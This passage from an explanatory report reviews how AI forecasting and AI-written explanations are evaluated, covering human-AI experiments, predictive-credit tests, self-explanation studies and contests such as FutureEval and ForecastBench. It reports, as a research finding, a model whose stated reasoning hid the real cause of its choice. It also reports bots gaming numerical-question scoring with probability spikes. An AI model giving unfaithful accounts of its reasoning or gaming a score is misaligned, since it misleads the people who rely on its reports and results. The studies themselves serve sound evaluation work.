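Such gains don't show how much the assistant's claims contributed. Using the assistant may also have made people think longer, break the problem into parts or notice that they had misread the question. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism. The control group differed from the others in at least two ways, because its model was weaker and also refused to give forecasts. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people did better than they would have alone.

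Comparing the careful and overconfident assistants helps a little to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of better claims, because both allowed the same kind of conversation. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the careful assistant reduced the average error by 0.27 and the overconfident one by 0.20. But the overconfident assistant's figures were often better than people's own guesses and could have produced much of the 0.20 by themselves, so we can't conclude that about three quarters of the benefit came from conversation.

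*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, July 2026), a small pilot study, suggests that the reader matters at least as much as the claim. Ming put people in teams of three and gave them live Polymarket questions. Some teams could use a language model. Each person entered an individual forecast, and Ming later sorted the people who had access to a model by how they had used it.

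| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

The models alone averaged 0.055, and the market's forecasts scored 0.035. People who used a model only to check their own guess did worse than someone who always answers 50%, even though the models' forecasts were good. The 42 people who had a model averaged about 0.136, hardly better than the 0.147 of people without one. A tester who looked only at this average would conclude that the models' claims were nearly useless.

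These comparisons can't show causation, because Ming didn't assign people to the ways of working, and the nine who reasoned back and forth also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Two of the groups are also very small.

Ming also tried a "Socratic" model, which asked questions instead of giving answers, on a separate pool of 30 people. People of the type who would otherwise have copied the answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI, so answers seem to have helped them more than the conversation did. But this model came from the weakest tier in the study, so its questions may also have been less helpful.

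Other evidence suggests that discussion can protect people from a bad claim. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged the answers to questions after seeing a language model's guess, and some also saw its arguments. People tended to move toward the guess, with no sign that this improved their accuracy overall. But when the guess was wrong, those who saw arguments were more accurate than those who didn't. Perhaps a weak argument gives readers something to find fault with. The finding about arguments was exploratory, and the questions did not involve forecasting.

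*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) tested AI agents that joined the discussions of small groups of people forecasting sports results. When choosing between two teams, groups with agents were significantly more accurate than Las Vegas betting odds implied (p = 0.002), but their advantage over groups without agents was of borderline significance (p = 0.050). When predicting whether a number would be over or under a given line, both kinds of group did worse than the odds implied. The paper's hypothesis is that agents help people who already understand the subject but not people who are largely guessing. Schoenegger and colleagues' study seems to provide a counterexample, since both assistants helped on a question about monthly counts of AI papers, a subject few participants can have known much about.

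More than 80% of participants who answered a survey agreed that the agents made useful contributions and helped the group reach better forecasts. These opinions can't replace a comparison of scores, because people may find an agent just as helpful on questions where it doesn't improve the forecast.

An experiment could separate the effect of a model's forecast from the effect of conversation by randomly assigning people to four groups. The first would read a fixed text containing the model's forecast, and the second would read the same text with a false forecast in its place. The third would talk to a model that withholds its forecast, and the fourth would work alone for the same length of time. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups would measure what the forecast contributed, and the difference between the last two would measure how much conversation helped. The text would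 have to be fixed because people who chat freely with a model each receive different claims, so nobody could tell which claim improved their predictions.

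## Scientific explanations tested against experiments that were then run

Ning and colleagues used a similar design to test an AI agent's explanations of why planned changes to machine-learning models should affect performance. The experiments were training runs on a computer, so the team could do 336 of them and measure every outcome exactly.

### Three forecasts of one experiment

Each case starts with a description of the existing model, its results so far and the planned change. The second forecaster, a language model, reads one of three texts:

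- the description alone (D)
- the description and the *matched explanation*, which the agent wrote for this case (M)
- the description and a donor explanation, which the agent wrote for another case (S, for "shuffled")

If R is the average loss under each condition, such as the average error, two differences matter:

gain over the description = R(D) − R(M)

gain over the donor = R(S) − R(M)

The uplift is the gain over the description. Ning and colleagues call the improvement in forecasts *predictive credit*. They look for both gains before concluding that an explanation contains information specific to its case.

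Of the 336 cases, 72 used Tox21, a collection of laboratory results on whether chemicals trigger biological responses linked to toxicity. In each, a simple statistical model learned to predict one response from the structure of molecules. Its performance measure was ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

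Ning and colleagues illustrate the method with a case they picked by its place in the list, before looking at its outcome. The model predicted whether a molecule activates a receptor called AhR. Its input was a "fingerprint" that records the fragments around each atom in the molecule, and the planned change was to extend their radius from 2 to 3. The agent predicted that this would lower the ROC AUC by 0.010 because of collisions, in which different fragments share a position in the fingerprint.

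The donor explanation came from a case with the same response, the same amount of data and the same change, but a different random seed. There the agent had predicted a *rise* of 0.012, because the larger fragments would capture extended aromatic structures. The ROC AUC in the original case actually fell by 0.020, which gives these errors:

| What the second forecaster read | Average forecast | Error |
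|---|---|---|
| Description only | −0.003 | 0.017 |
| Description and matched explanation | −0.013 | 0.007 |
| Description and donor explanation | +0.001 | 0.021 |

The gains are 0.010 over the description and 0.014 over the donor. But the ROC AUC also fell in the donor's own case, by 0.010. The agent had given opposite explanations for the same change and got the direction right only here, so this success may have been luck.

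### How the forecasts were scored

The second forecaster also gave a range, from L to U, that it thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The score for this range is the *interval score* (lower is better):

interval score = (U − L) + 10 × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

The actual fall was 0.020, so a range from −0.03 to +0.01 would score its width, 0.04. A range from −0.01 to +0.01 is narrower but misses by 0.01, so it would score its width, 0.02, plus a penalty of 0.10, for a total of 0.12.

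The factor of 10 makes this a proper scoring rule for an 80% range. Moving one end outward by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty, but reduces it by ten times as much if the outcome lies beyond that end. The move lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of such an outcome is above 10%, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side. Unlike likelihood lift, the score depends only on the numbers the forecaster states, so an explanation can't improve it just by sharing vocabulary with the result.

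Ning and colleagues froze the records of 3,708 planned model calls, including the explanations and forecasts, before they looked at the outcomes. They also fixed their decision rules in advance. When a model failed to give a usable reply, they substituted a default and kept the case, so the average couldn't improve just because failed cases were left out.

They then applied five checks:

- Commitment: did the agent make testable predictions before the outcome was known?
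- Delivery: did the content of the explanation reach the second forecaster?
- Value: did the explanation improve on the description alone, and on simple rules such as always predicting improvement?
- Alignment: did the matched explanation help more than the donor?
- Sensitivity: could the second forecaster use information already known to be relevant?

They measured commitment by checking each proposal for six items: a direction, a number or range, an intermediate quantity to watch, the conditions under which the change should help, a result that would prove the explanation wrong, and a prediction about a different change. In a set of 120 cases with artificial data, none of the 60 ordinary proposals contained all six, and only one gave the size of the effect. When the agent had to fill in a form, or *card*, with a field for each item, it supplied all six in 59 of 60 cases.

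The form made the agent's claims testable but no more accurate. The agent predicted the right direction 57.6% of the time with the form and 59.6% without it. Asking a model for specifics is therefore an easy way to fix vagueness, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model's predictions.

### What the 336 cases showed

None of the three sets of cases confirmed that matched explanations made forecasts more accurate than the description alone. On Tox21, where DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the explanations and made the forecasts, the averages were:

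| What the second forecaster read | Gap between two repeat forecasts | Average error | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0100 | 0.0206 | 0.0897 |
| Description and matched card | 0.0036 | 0.0204 | 0.0924 |
| Description and donor card | 0.0041 | 0.0202 | 0.0895 |

The errors are almost identical, but the cards made two forecasts of the same experiment agree more closely. Matched cards brought them 64.5% closer together and donor cards 59.1% closer, so most of the effect came from having any card at all. Each card contained numbers, and both forecasts probably moved toward them, so if those numbers are wrong, the forecasts will agree on a wrong answer.

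This suggests that consistent answers are not necessarily reliable. However, the size of the effect is uncertain. When Ning and colleagues gave the Tox21 cards to another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched cards again reduced the gap, by 60.6%. But in a later run with the same model and prompts, the reduction was only about a quarter as large in absolute terms and was compatible with zero. On 144 cases from OpenML, a public collection of datasets, cards did not reduce the average gap.

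V4 Flash also forecast less accurately with the cards. Its average error on Tox21 rose from 0.0182 with the description alone to 0.0202 with the matched card. In the later run, all seven versions of the card that Ning and colleagues tried gave a slightly larger error than no card. The decision rule set in advance for Tox21 tested for harm, and V4 Pro's forecasts didn't meet it, so the main Tox21 result confirms neither benefit nor harm.

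The clearest harm was to stated uncertainty in the cases with artificial data. Matched explanations led the forecaster to widen its 80% ranges for the change in accuracy from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points. The wider ranges contained only slightly more outcomes (61%, up from 59%), and the interval score worsened from 19.3 to 23.1.

One comparison in that set did favour the matched explanations. On log loss, another measure of the model's performance, the average error was 0.191 with a matched explanation and 0.241 with a donor. But these donors concerned a different change to the model, so they could easily have misled the forecaster. The average error with the description alone was 0.227, and the matched explanations' improvement over that was not statistically significant.

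The agent predicted the direction of change little better than a fixed rule would have. In the same set, it made 111 explicit predictions of direction, 109 of which were that the change would help. It was right 65 times (58.6%), while always predicting improvement would have been right 64 times (57.7%). Without that comparison, a tester might have mistaken the 58.6% for modest scientific insight.

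In 30 of these cases, the team also ran a follow-up experiment that the agent had named beforehand. The agent predicted whether the effect would strengthen, weaken, reverse or stay the same, and it was right 11 times. Answering "stay the same" every time would also have been right 11 times, but the agent never gave that answer.

### A true note and a false one

A *positive control* is a test in which the experimenters know there is something to find. Without one, a null result could mean either that the explanations contained nothing useful or that the second forecaster couldn't use them.

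Ning and colleagues created 40 artificial tasks in pairs, with a linear relation between inputs and labels in one task of each pair and a nonlinear relation in the other. The planned change, adding squared terms to the model, raised its accuracy by an average of 11.4 percentage points in the nonlinear tasks and lowered it by an average of 1.1 points in the linear ones. Each task's public description left out the measurement that would have shown whether the relation was linear. The researchers wrote a note supplying the missing fact. As a control, they used the note from the other task in the pair, which was false for the task being tested.

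| What V4 Flash read | Average error (percentage points) | Gap between repeat forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 6.39 | 0.77 |
| Description and true note | 3.80 | 1.28 |
| Description and false note | 8.15 | 0.67 |

The true note cut the error by 41%, and the false note raised it by 28%. Someone who knew the two average effects, but not which task was which, could predict a gain of 5.2 points every time and be wrong by about 6.3 points. The forecaster did about as well with the description alone. The true note also made repeat forecasts agree less, the opposite of what happened on Tox21. This is further evidence that agreement and accuracy are separate.

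In another check, the researchers told V4 Pro the outcome of each OpenML experiment, and its forecast beat its description-only forecast in all 144 cases. This shows only that the model can copy a number, so the note about linearity is the better control. Even that note was unusually informative, because a single fact nearly settled whether the change would help.

### Reading the null results

The null results may have occurred because the explanations contained nothing new to the second forecaster. The agent wrote them from the same public information that the forecaster received, and on Tox21, V4 Pro was both agent and forecaster. The explanations might still have helped if the agent had reasoned more carefully than the forecaster would, but on Tox21 and OpenML the models did both jobs at a low reasoning setting. The true note in the positive control, by contrast, revealed a hidden fact.

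A weak second forecaster is at best a partial explanation. The positive control shows that the forecaster doesn't ignore everything it reads, but it may still miss subtle arguments. On OpenML, V4 Pro's average error from the description was 0.0837, compared with 0.0834 for predicting no change every time. One dataset of Brazilian house prices produced 37% of the forecaster's total error. Without that dataset, its average error was 0.055, slightly better than the 0.059 for predicting no change. A forecaster with so little skill may not be able to tell a good scientific argument from a bad one.

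The donor explanations may also have been too similar to the matched ones. On Tox21 and OpenML, they came from the same task and the same change with another random seed. The outcomes for the two seeds had the same sign in 27 of 36 Tox21 pairs and 54 of 72 OpenML pairs. When the researchers gave V4 Pro the actual outcome from the other seed on OpenML, its error fell from 0.092 to 0.046. An explanation that correctly described the general effect of a change would therefore have helped predict the outcome for either seed, and the comparison with the donor would have missed that benefit. But this can't explain why matched explanations did not beat the description alone, as they should have if the agent had understood the general effect.

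On OpenML, the agent wrote its explanations as free text, and the step that converted them into cards left 78 of the 144 cards empty. The researchers later gave V4 Flash the full text instead. The average errors were 0.0826 with the description, 0.0831 with the matched text and 0.0820 with the donor, so the empty cards don't seem to have hidden a large benefit.

The tests could also have missed a small benefit. On Tox21, the 95% interval for the effect of matched explanations on V4 Pro's average error runs from a reduction of about 15% to an increase of about 13%. That excludes a reduction like the 41% in the positive control, but not one of 10%, which would be valuable to a laboratory choosing among expensive experiments. The 72 cases also came from only 12 biological responses, so they provide much less evidence than 72 independent cases would.

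The lack of new information seems the most likely main cause, because it explains the failure to beat the description and fits the contradictory accounts of the same change to a fingerprint. The results cover only one family of models explaining routine adjustments to machine-learning systems, so they don't show that scientific explanations are useless for prediction in general.

### Hypotheses learned from data

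Explanations do better when their author has seen data that the second forecaster has not. *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HypoGeniC, a method that scores hypotheses by how well they predict labelled examples. In one task, a model reads genuine and fake hotel reviews and proposes rules for telling them apart. One rule was that reviews mentioning a special occasion, such as a birthday or wedding, are more likely to be genuine.

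A language model then uses the best rules to classify further examples. Each rule has a running score:

score = accuracy so far + α √(log t / n)

Here n is the number of examples on which the model has tried the rule, t is the number of training examples seen so far, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term raises the scores of rules that have been tried on few examples, so one unlucky mistake doesn't eliminate a good rule. When the current rules fail on enough examples, the model proposes new rules to cover those examples. The final test uses 300 examples held out from this process.

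On average across three models from 2023, the rules outperformed prompts with three worked examples by 13.9% on hotel reviews and 3.3% on choosing the more popular of two headlines. Rules written by one model also helped another classify examples. This comparison with prompts somewhat favours the rules, because they came from up to 200 labelled examples and the prompts contained only three. The rules did better than RoBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned on the same 200 examples, on headlines and tweets but not on hotel reviews.

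*Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach by drawing on published research as well as data. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports that ExperiGen, a newer system that refines its hypotheses through repeated tests, had the best accuracy in 9 of 10 benchmark settings. Some of these settings used data from a different source, period or subject, which tests a general rule better than more examples of the same kind would. But a rule can predict labels well without identifying a cause, as when genuine reviews often mention a wedding even though adding one to a fake review wouldn't make it genuine.

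*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing causes because its agent chooses experiments and predicts their results before running them. The agent keeps several competing hypotheses, each written as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. It looks for an experiment for which the hypotheses give different predictions, records those predictions, runs the experiment and revises the equations that failed. A revised hypothesis must also fit the earlier results.

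Zhao and colleagues tested this on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the normalised squared error of its predictions was 0.00028, compared with 0.028 for the ordinary agent supplied with the benchmark. When they replaced the equations with free-text hypotheses, the error rose to 0.078.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the finished equations to a weaker model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, which directly tests whether the equations help a second forecaster. Its error was 0.19 without help, 0.063 with equations it had developed itself and 0.00011 with those developed by GPT-5.6 Sol. The equations summarised many experiments, so they contained plenty of new information. The weaker model could also use them to calculate the answer, perhaps without needing to understand them. The worlds were simulated, and Zhao and colleagues regard noisy, expensive real experiments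 as the next step.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected over 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models. They gave language models knowledge drawn from past experiments and asked them to predict the results of changes the models hadn't seen. The knowledge raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 within the same research setting, and it also helped in other settings. Adding it could improve the ranking of proposed changes more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. Ning and colleagues studied the same sort of experiments, so the subject matter was not the obstacle in their study.

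### Forecasts of research results without an explanation

Other researchers ask a model to predict an experiment's result directly. These tests avoid the problem of a weak reader, but they don't measure how good the model's explanations are.

BrainBench tests whether models can predict the findings of neuroscience studies from descriptions of the studies. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that models did better than human experts on this task. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models two competing research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, did no better than chance, even when they could look up related papers. The paper also tested a purpose-built system on unpublished projects,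 which protects against the system having already read the results.

Training seems to help here. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on pairs of ideas whose benchmark results were known, and the small models matched or beat frontier models. The data came from public leaderboards for language tasks, so the models may have learned which kinds of idea tend to win there. That would be useful for choosing experiments but would not explain why an idea works.

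### Explanations of a model's own behaviour

Explanations have a better record when they are used to predict the behaviour of the model that wrote them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gave an early definition of this test, *counterfactual simulatability*. A reader sees a model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a related question. Running the model on that question shows within seconds whether the prediction was right.

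Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied the test to 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). In a typical question, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease from a short profile. The second forecaster then predicted the model's answer for another patient whose profile differed in one or two respects, such as age. It made this prediction both with and without the model's explanation. The full set contained 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics.

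Mayne and colleagues report the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. Perfect scores were impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36% and the highest possible was 78%.

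Mayne and colleagues also used a control similar to a donor explanation, but stricter. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3. Around nine tenths of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the model explaining itself. The remaining benefit was statistically significant in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack.

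The average also includes some bad explanations. For 5% to 15% of explanations, all five second forecasters predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that one should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the numbers were still equal. On ethical dilemmas like this, the average normalised gain was only 6%, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

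*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit for more unusual behaviour. Their system searches real conversations for surprising responses and edits the prompts to find the cause. For instance, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short program did. The program's two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min", and when the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. The second forecaster reads the original conversation and predicts whether such an edit will change the behaviour.

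Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, but the explanations did not improve the predictions of any of the five second forecasters. Three tools that read a model's internal activity also didn't help in tests on Gemma 3 and the smaller Qwen model. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

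The result probably differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the questions were different. A patient's profile contains a handful of features, so an explanation that names the important ones narrows the possibilities a great deal. An open conversation has countless features, and Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for behaviour that was hard to anticipate. For example, one model had to choose two shows from a list and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its written reasoning, the model cited the show's popularity, but the main cause was that the show came first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

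Training made models' predictions more useful but did not reliably improve their explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of examples to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. Another model trained on the same examples did just as well, so the researchers found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report.

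When they instead trained models to write explanations, the explanations helped weak second forecasters but misled strong ones, which had already predicted well without them. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. The same explanation can therefore have positive or negative uplift depending on which forecaster reads it, so a tester who uses only a weak forecaster could reward explanations that make a stronger one less accurate.

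## Live forecasting contests

In a live forecasting contest, the model being tested gives the probabilities, so there is no second forecaster. Most of the current evidence comes from ForecastBench and FutureEval, a series of tournaments and rankings that Metaculus runs.

### How FutureEval runs

Every four months, outside developers enter *bots* in a FutureEval tournament. A bot is a program that uses one or more language models to forecast. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give the same fixed prompt to many different models. A team of ten hand-picked professionals, the *Pros*, answers about 100 of the tournament's questions, so people and bots forecast the same events at about the same time.

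The spring 2026 tournament had 327 questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. A new question appeared every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later. The Pros had three days to answer each of their questions, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days, without seeing the Pros' forecasts or discussion. Metaculus later annulled 30 questions.

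When a question is open for only 90 minutes, forecasters have little time to update their predictions. On the main Metaculus site, questions often stay open for weeks, and the usual score averages a forecaster's accuracy over that time. An entrant who notices relevant news a week before everyone else gains a lot. The score therefore rewards attention, where programs have an obvious advantage, as well as judgment.

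The bots' ranking uses a *peer score*, which is 100 times a forecaster's average lead over its rivals in logarithmic score. Suppose three bots put an event at 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their peer scores are +49.0, +5.9 and −54.9, which add up to zero. A surprising outcome lowers everyone's logarithmic score, so the peer score partly corrects for how hard a question was. The same forecasts would get a lower peer score against better rivals.

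Contests need a rule for unanswered questions, because a forecaster judged on average accuracy could skip the hard ones. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, so a skipped question counts as zero, the same as an average forecast. In spring 2026 a bot called futuresearch answered only 51 questions and finished 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. That average may reflect skill or just luck, and 51 questions are too few to tell.

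Some bots gained points without forecasting any better. For a question with a numerical answer, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, forecasters submit a probability curve. The bots put all the probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers. People couldn't do this because they had to draw their curves by hand on a screen. When Metaculus finds such a question, it changes the question to a format with a fixed list of possible answers.

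### Bots against professionals

To compare bots with Pros, Metaculus combines each group into a team, taking the median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It picks the ten bots by their results on questions that the Pros did *not* answer. If it had picked them by their results on the shared questions, the team would have consisted partly of bots that got lucky on exactly those questions. The *head-to-head score* on a question is then

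100 × ln(bot team's probability for the outcome / Pro team's probability for the outcome)

If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 70% and the event happens, the bots score −15.4. If it doesn't happen, they score +28.8.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for all six seasons in which both teams took part. The table adds 95% intervals. The summer interval is an approximation calculated from the reported p-value.

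| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. An average of −0.26 means the bots' probability was typically 0.3% lower.

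The contest included only yes-or-no questions in 2024 and added numerical and multiple-choice ones in 2025. The Pros' lead tends to be larger on the added types, which could explain why the bots seem to get worse until the middle of 2025. The change in question types doesn't explain the bots' later improvement, because on yes-or-no questions alone the bot team's score rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.5 in spring 2026.

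The summer p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would turn up about 94% of the time. This gives no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove the teams were equal, since the interval includes leads of up to about six points for either side. Wilson reports that individual Pros still took the top four places when people and bots were ranked together, and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

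### How many questions a contest needs

Testers get the most from their questions by comparing two forecasters on the same ones, because a surprising outcome then hurts both and partly cancels out. Let σ be the standard deviation, from question to question, of the difference between their Brier scores. Let δ be the true average difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about

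n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. If σ is 0.2 and δ is 0.02, n is roughly 780. Halving the gap to 0.01 would quadruple that to more than 3,100.

Testers need more questions when the questions are correlated. If they come in groups of m about related events, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, testers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so testers need about 2,200 questions instead of 780.

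For the 2026 World Cup, six language models each made seven predictions about each of the 104 matches, or 728 predictions per model. One late goal can change whether several of a match's seven predictions are correct, so the number of independent tests may not be much above 104. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason.

FutureEval's seasons are small by this standard. The spring 2026 interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points over 99 shared questions. With that spread, 99 questions give a good chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and would easily have detected the previous year's 20-point gap. But confirming that the Pros were 1.25 points better would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 such seasons, and the same bots would no longer be running by then.

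### Luck and the Metaculus Cup

The September 2026 headlines about AI forecasting came from a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. Metaculus adds new topical questions every week. AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, which no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The winner was Mantic, a London start-up, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026). That headline wrongly calls the 676 entrants superforecasters, because beginners can enter too.

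The Cup is weaker evidence than the publicity suggests, because it has only about fifty questions, as Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). If 100 equally good entrants had Brier scores that varied randomly around the average on each question, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the luckiest should beat the average by about 0.07 after fifty questions by chance alone. The standings also change late in the contest. On 20 August, a few weeks before the reports of its win, Mantic's bot was only fifth, behind two other bots and two people.

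Those standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), which compares the Cup to an exhibition match. De Neufville works with Preseen, a forecasting company whose system came third in the spring Cup, so this cautious comparison isn't self-serving. Still, luck can't easily explain why bots held five of the top ten places that day. Good results from several systems are more convincing than a single win, though when bots are built on the same few models, some of their lucky forecasts will be the same.

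### ForecastBench and its superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench has many more questions than the Cup and a more awkward human baseline. It creates data questions by filling templates with figures such as share prices, and takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Developers can submit systems that use any tools, and a system appears on the main tournament leaderboard 50 days after submission.

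The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, found that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the gap of 0.020 would close in about a year and a quarter. The institute projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

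In July 2026, slightly before that date, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. AI had already matched the superforecasters on data questions in May. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which often concern one-off events where a base rate is harder to look up.

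The human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so no superforecaster answered the questions that the 2026 systems answered. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison pits improving AI systems against a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its objection is fair. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

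ForecastBench compares systems that answered different questions by adjusting their scores for difficulty. Suppose some forecasters answered both an old and a new set of questions, with average Brier scores of 0.10 on the old set and 0.14 on the new one. The new questions then look harder by 0.04, so a system that scores 0.13 on them gets an adjusted score of 0.09. But this works only if the forecasters who answered both sets were equally good both times. Language models are poorly suited to this role over long periods, because their forecasts get worse as their training data go out of date. If their Brier scores rose by 0.02 for that reason alone, the adjustment would overstate the difficulty of the new questions by 0.02, and every newer system would look 0.02 better than it is, an error as large as the whole gap of October 2025. Metaculus has a similar problem in ranking models, and it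 counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast.

With many systems being evaluated, one could also beat the superforecasters by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster's worry that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." This applies better to a single system at the top than to the July results as a whole, since 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard uses only data questions, where access to data helps most.

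The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval's result was much the same as the institute's earlier one, but it is the better evidence for parity until the new results are out, because its Pros and bots answered the same questions in the same week.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. A system that repeats this price adds no new information, but it will score about as well as the market, which is usually very good.

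Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared forecasters with the market price instead of with the superforecasters. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. So when Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on market questions, neither had clearly improved on the market price, which both could have copied.

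A forecaster who scores worse than the market can still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two unrelated factors each raise or lower it, one by 20 percentage points and the other by 10. The market price reflects only the larger factor, so it is 70% or 30%. An independent model uses only the smaller one, so its forecast is 60% or 40%.

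| Forecast | Average Brier score | Score when combined with the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.21 | – |
| Model that copies the price | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Independent model | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A leaderboard would rank the copier above the independent model, though only the independent model improves the market's forecast. The last column again measures uplift, with the market as the reader. Averaging the independent model's forecast with the market's would score about 0.213, slightly worse than the market alone, so a good combination requires learning from past outcomes how much weight to give each forecast.

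*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint from Vaticinus Research, measured added information across 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026. Leading models added almost none, and the amount did not rise with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but that comparison uses the single round with published human forecasts. These results don't contradict Dominus, since the table shows how a forecaster can add information without beating the price.

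*AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that did worse than the consensus on liquid prediction markets, but combining the two did better than the consensus alone. The independent model in the table shows the same pattern. The system had its own searches and statistical corrections, so it may have found information that a bare model given a price would not.

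Contests can discourage copying by asking questions that no market covers, or by hiding other people's forecasts. FutureEval hides the Pros' forecasts, but a bot can still search for a market on a similar question. The most informative fix is to publish each system's uplift over the market price beside its score, so that readers can easily see when a high-ranking system has no uplift.

### What the winning number says about the model

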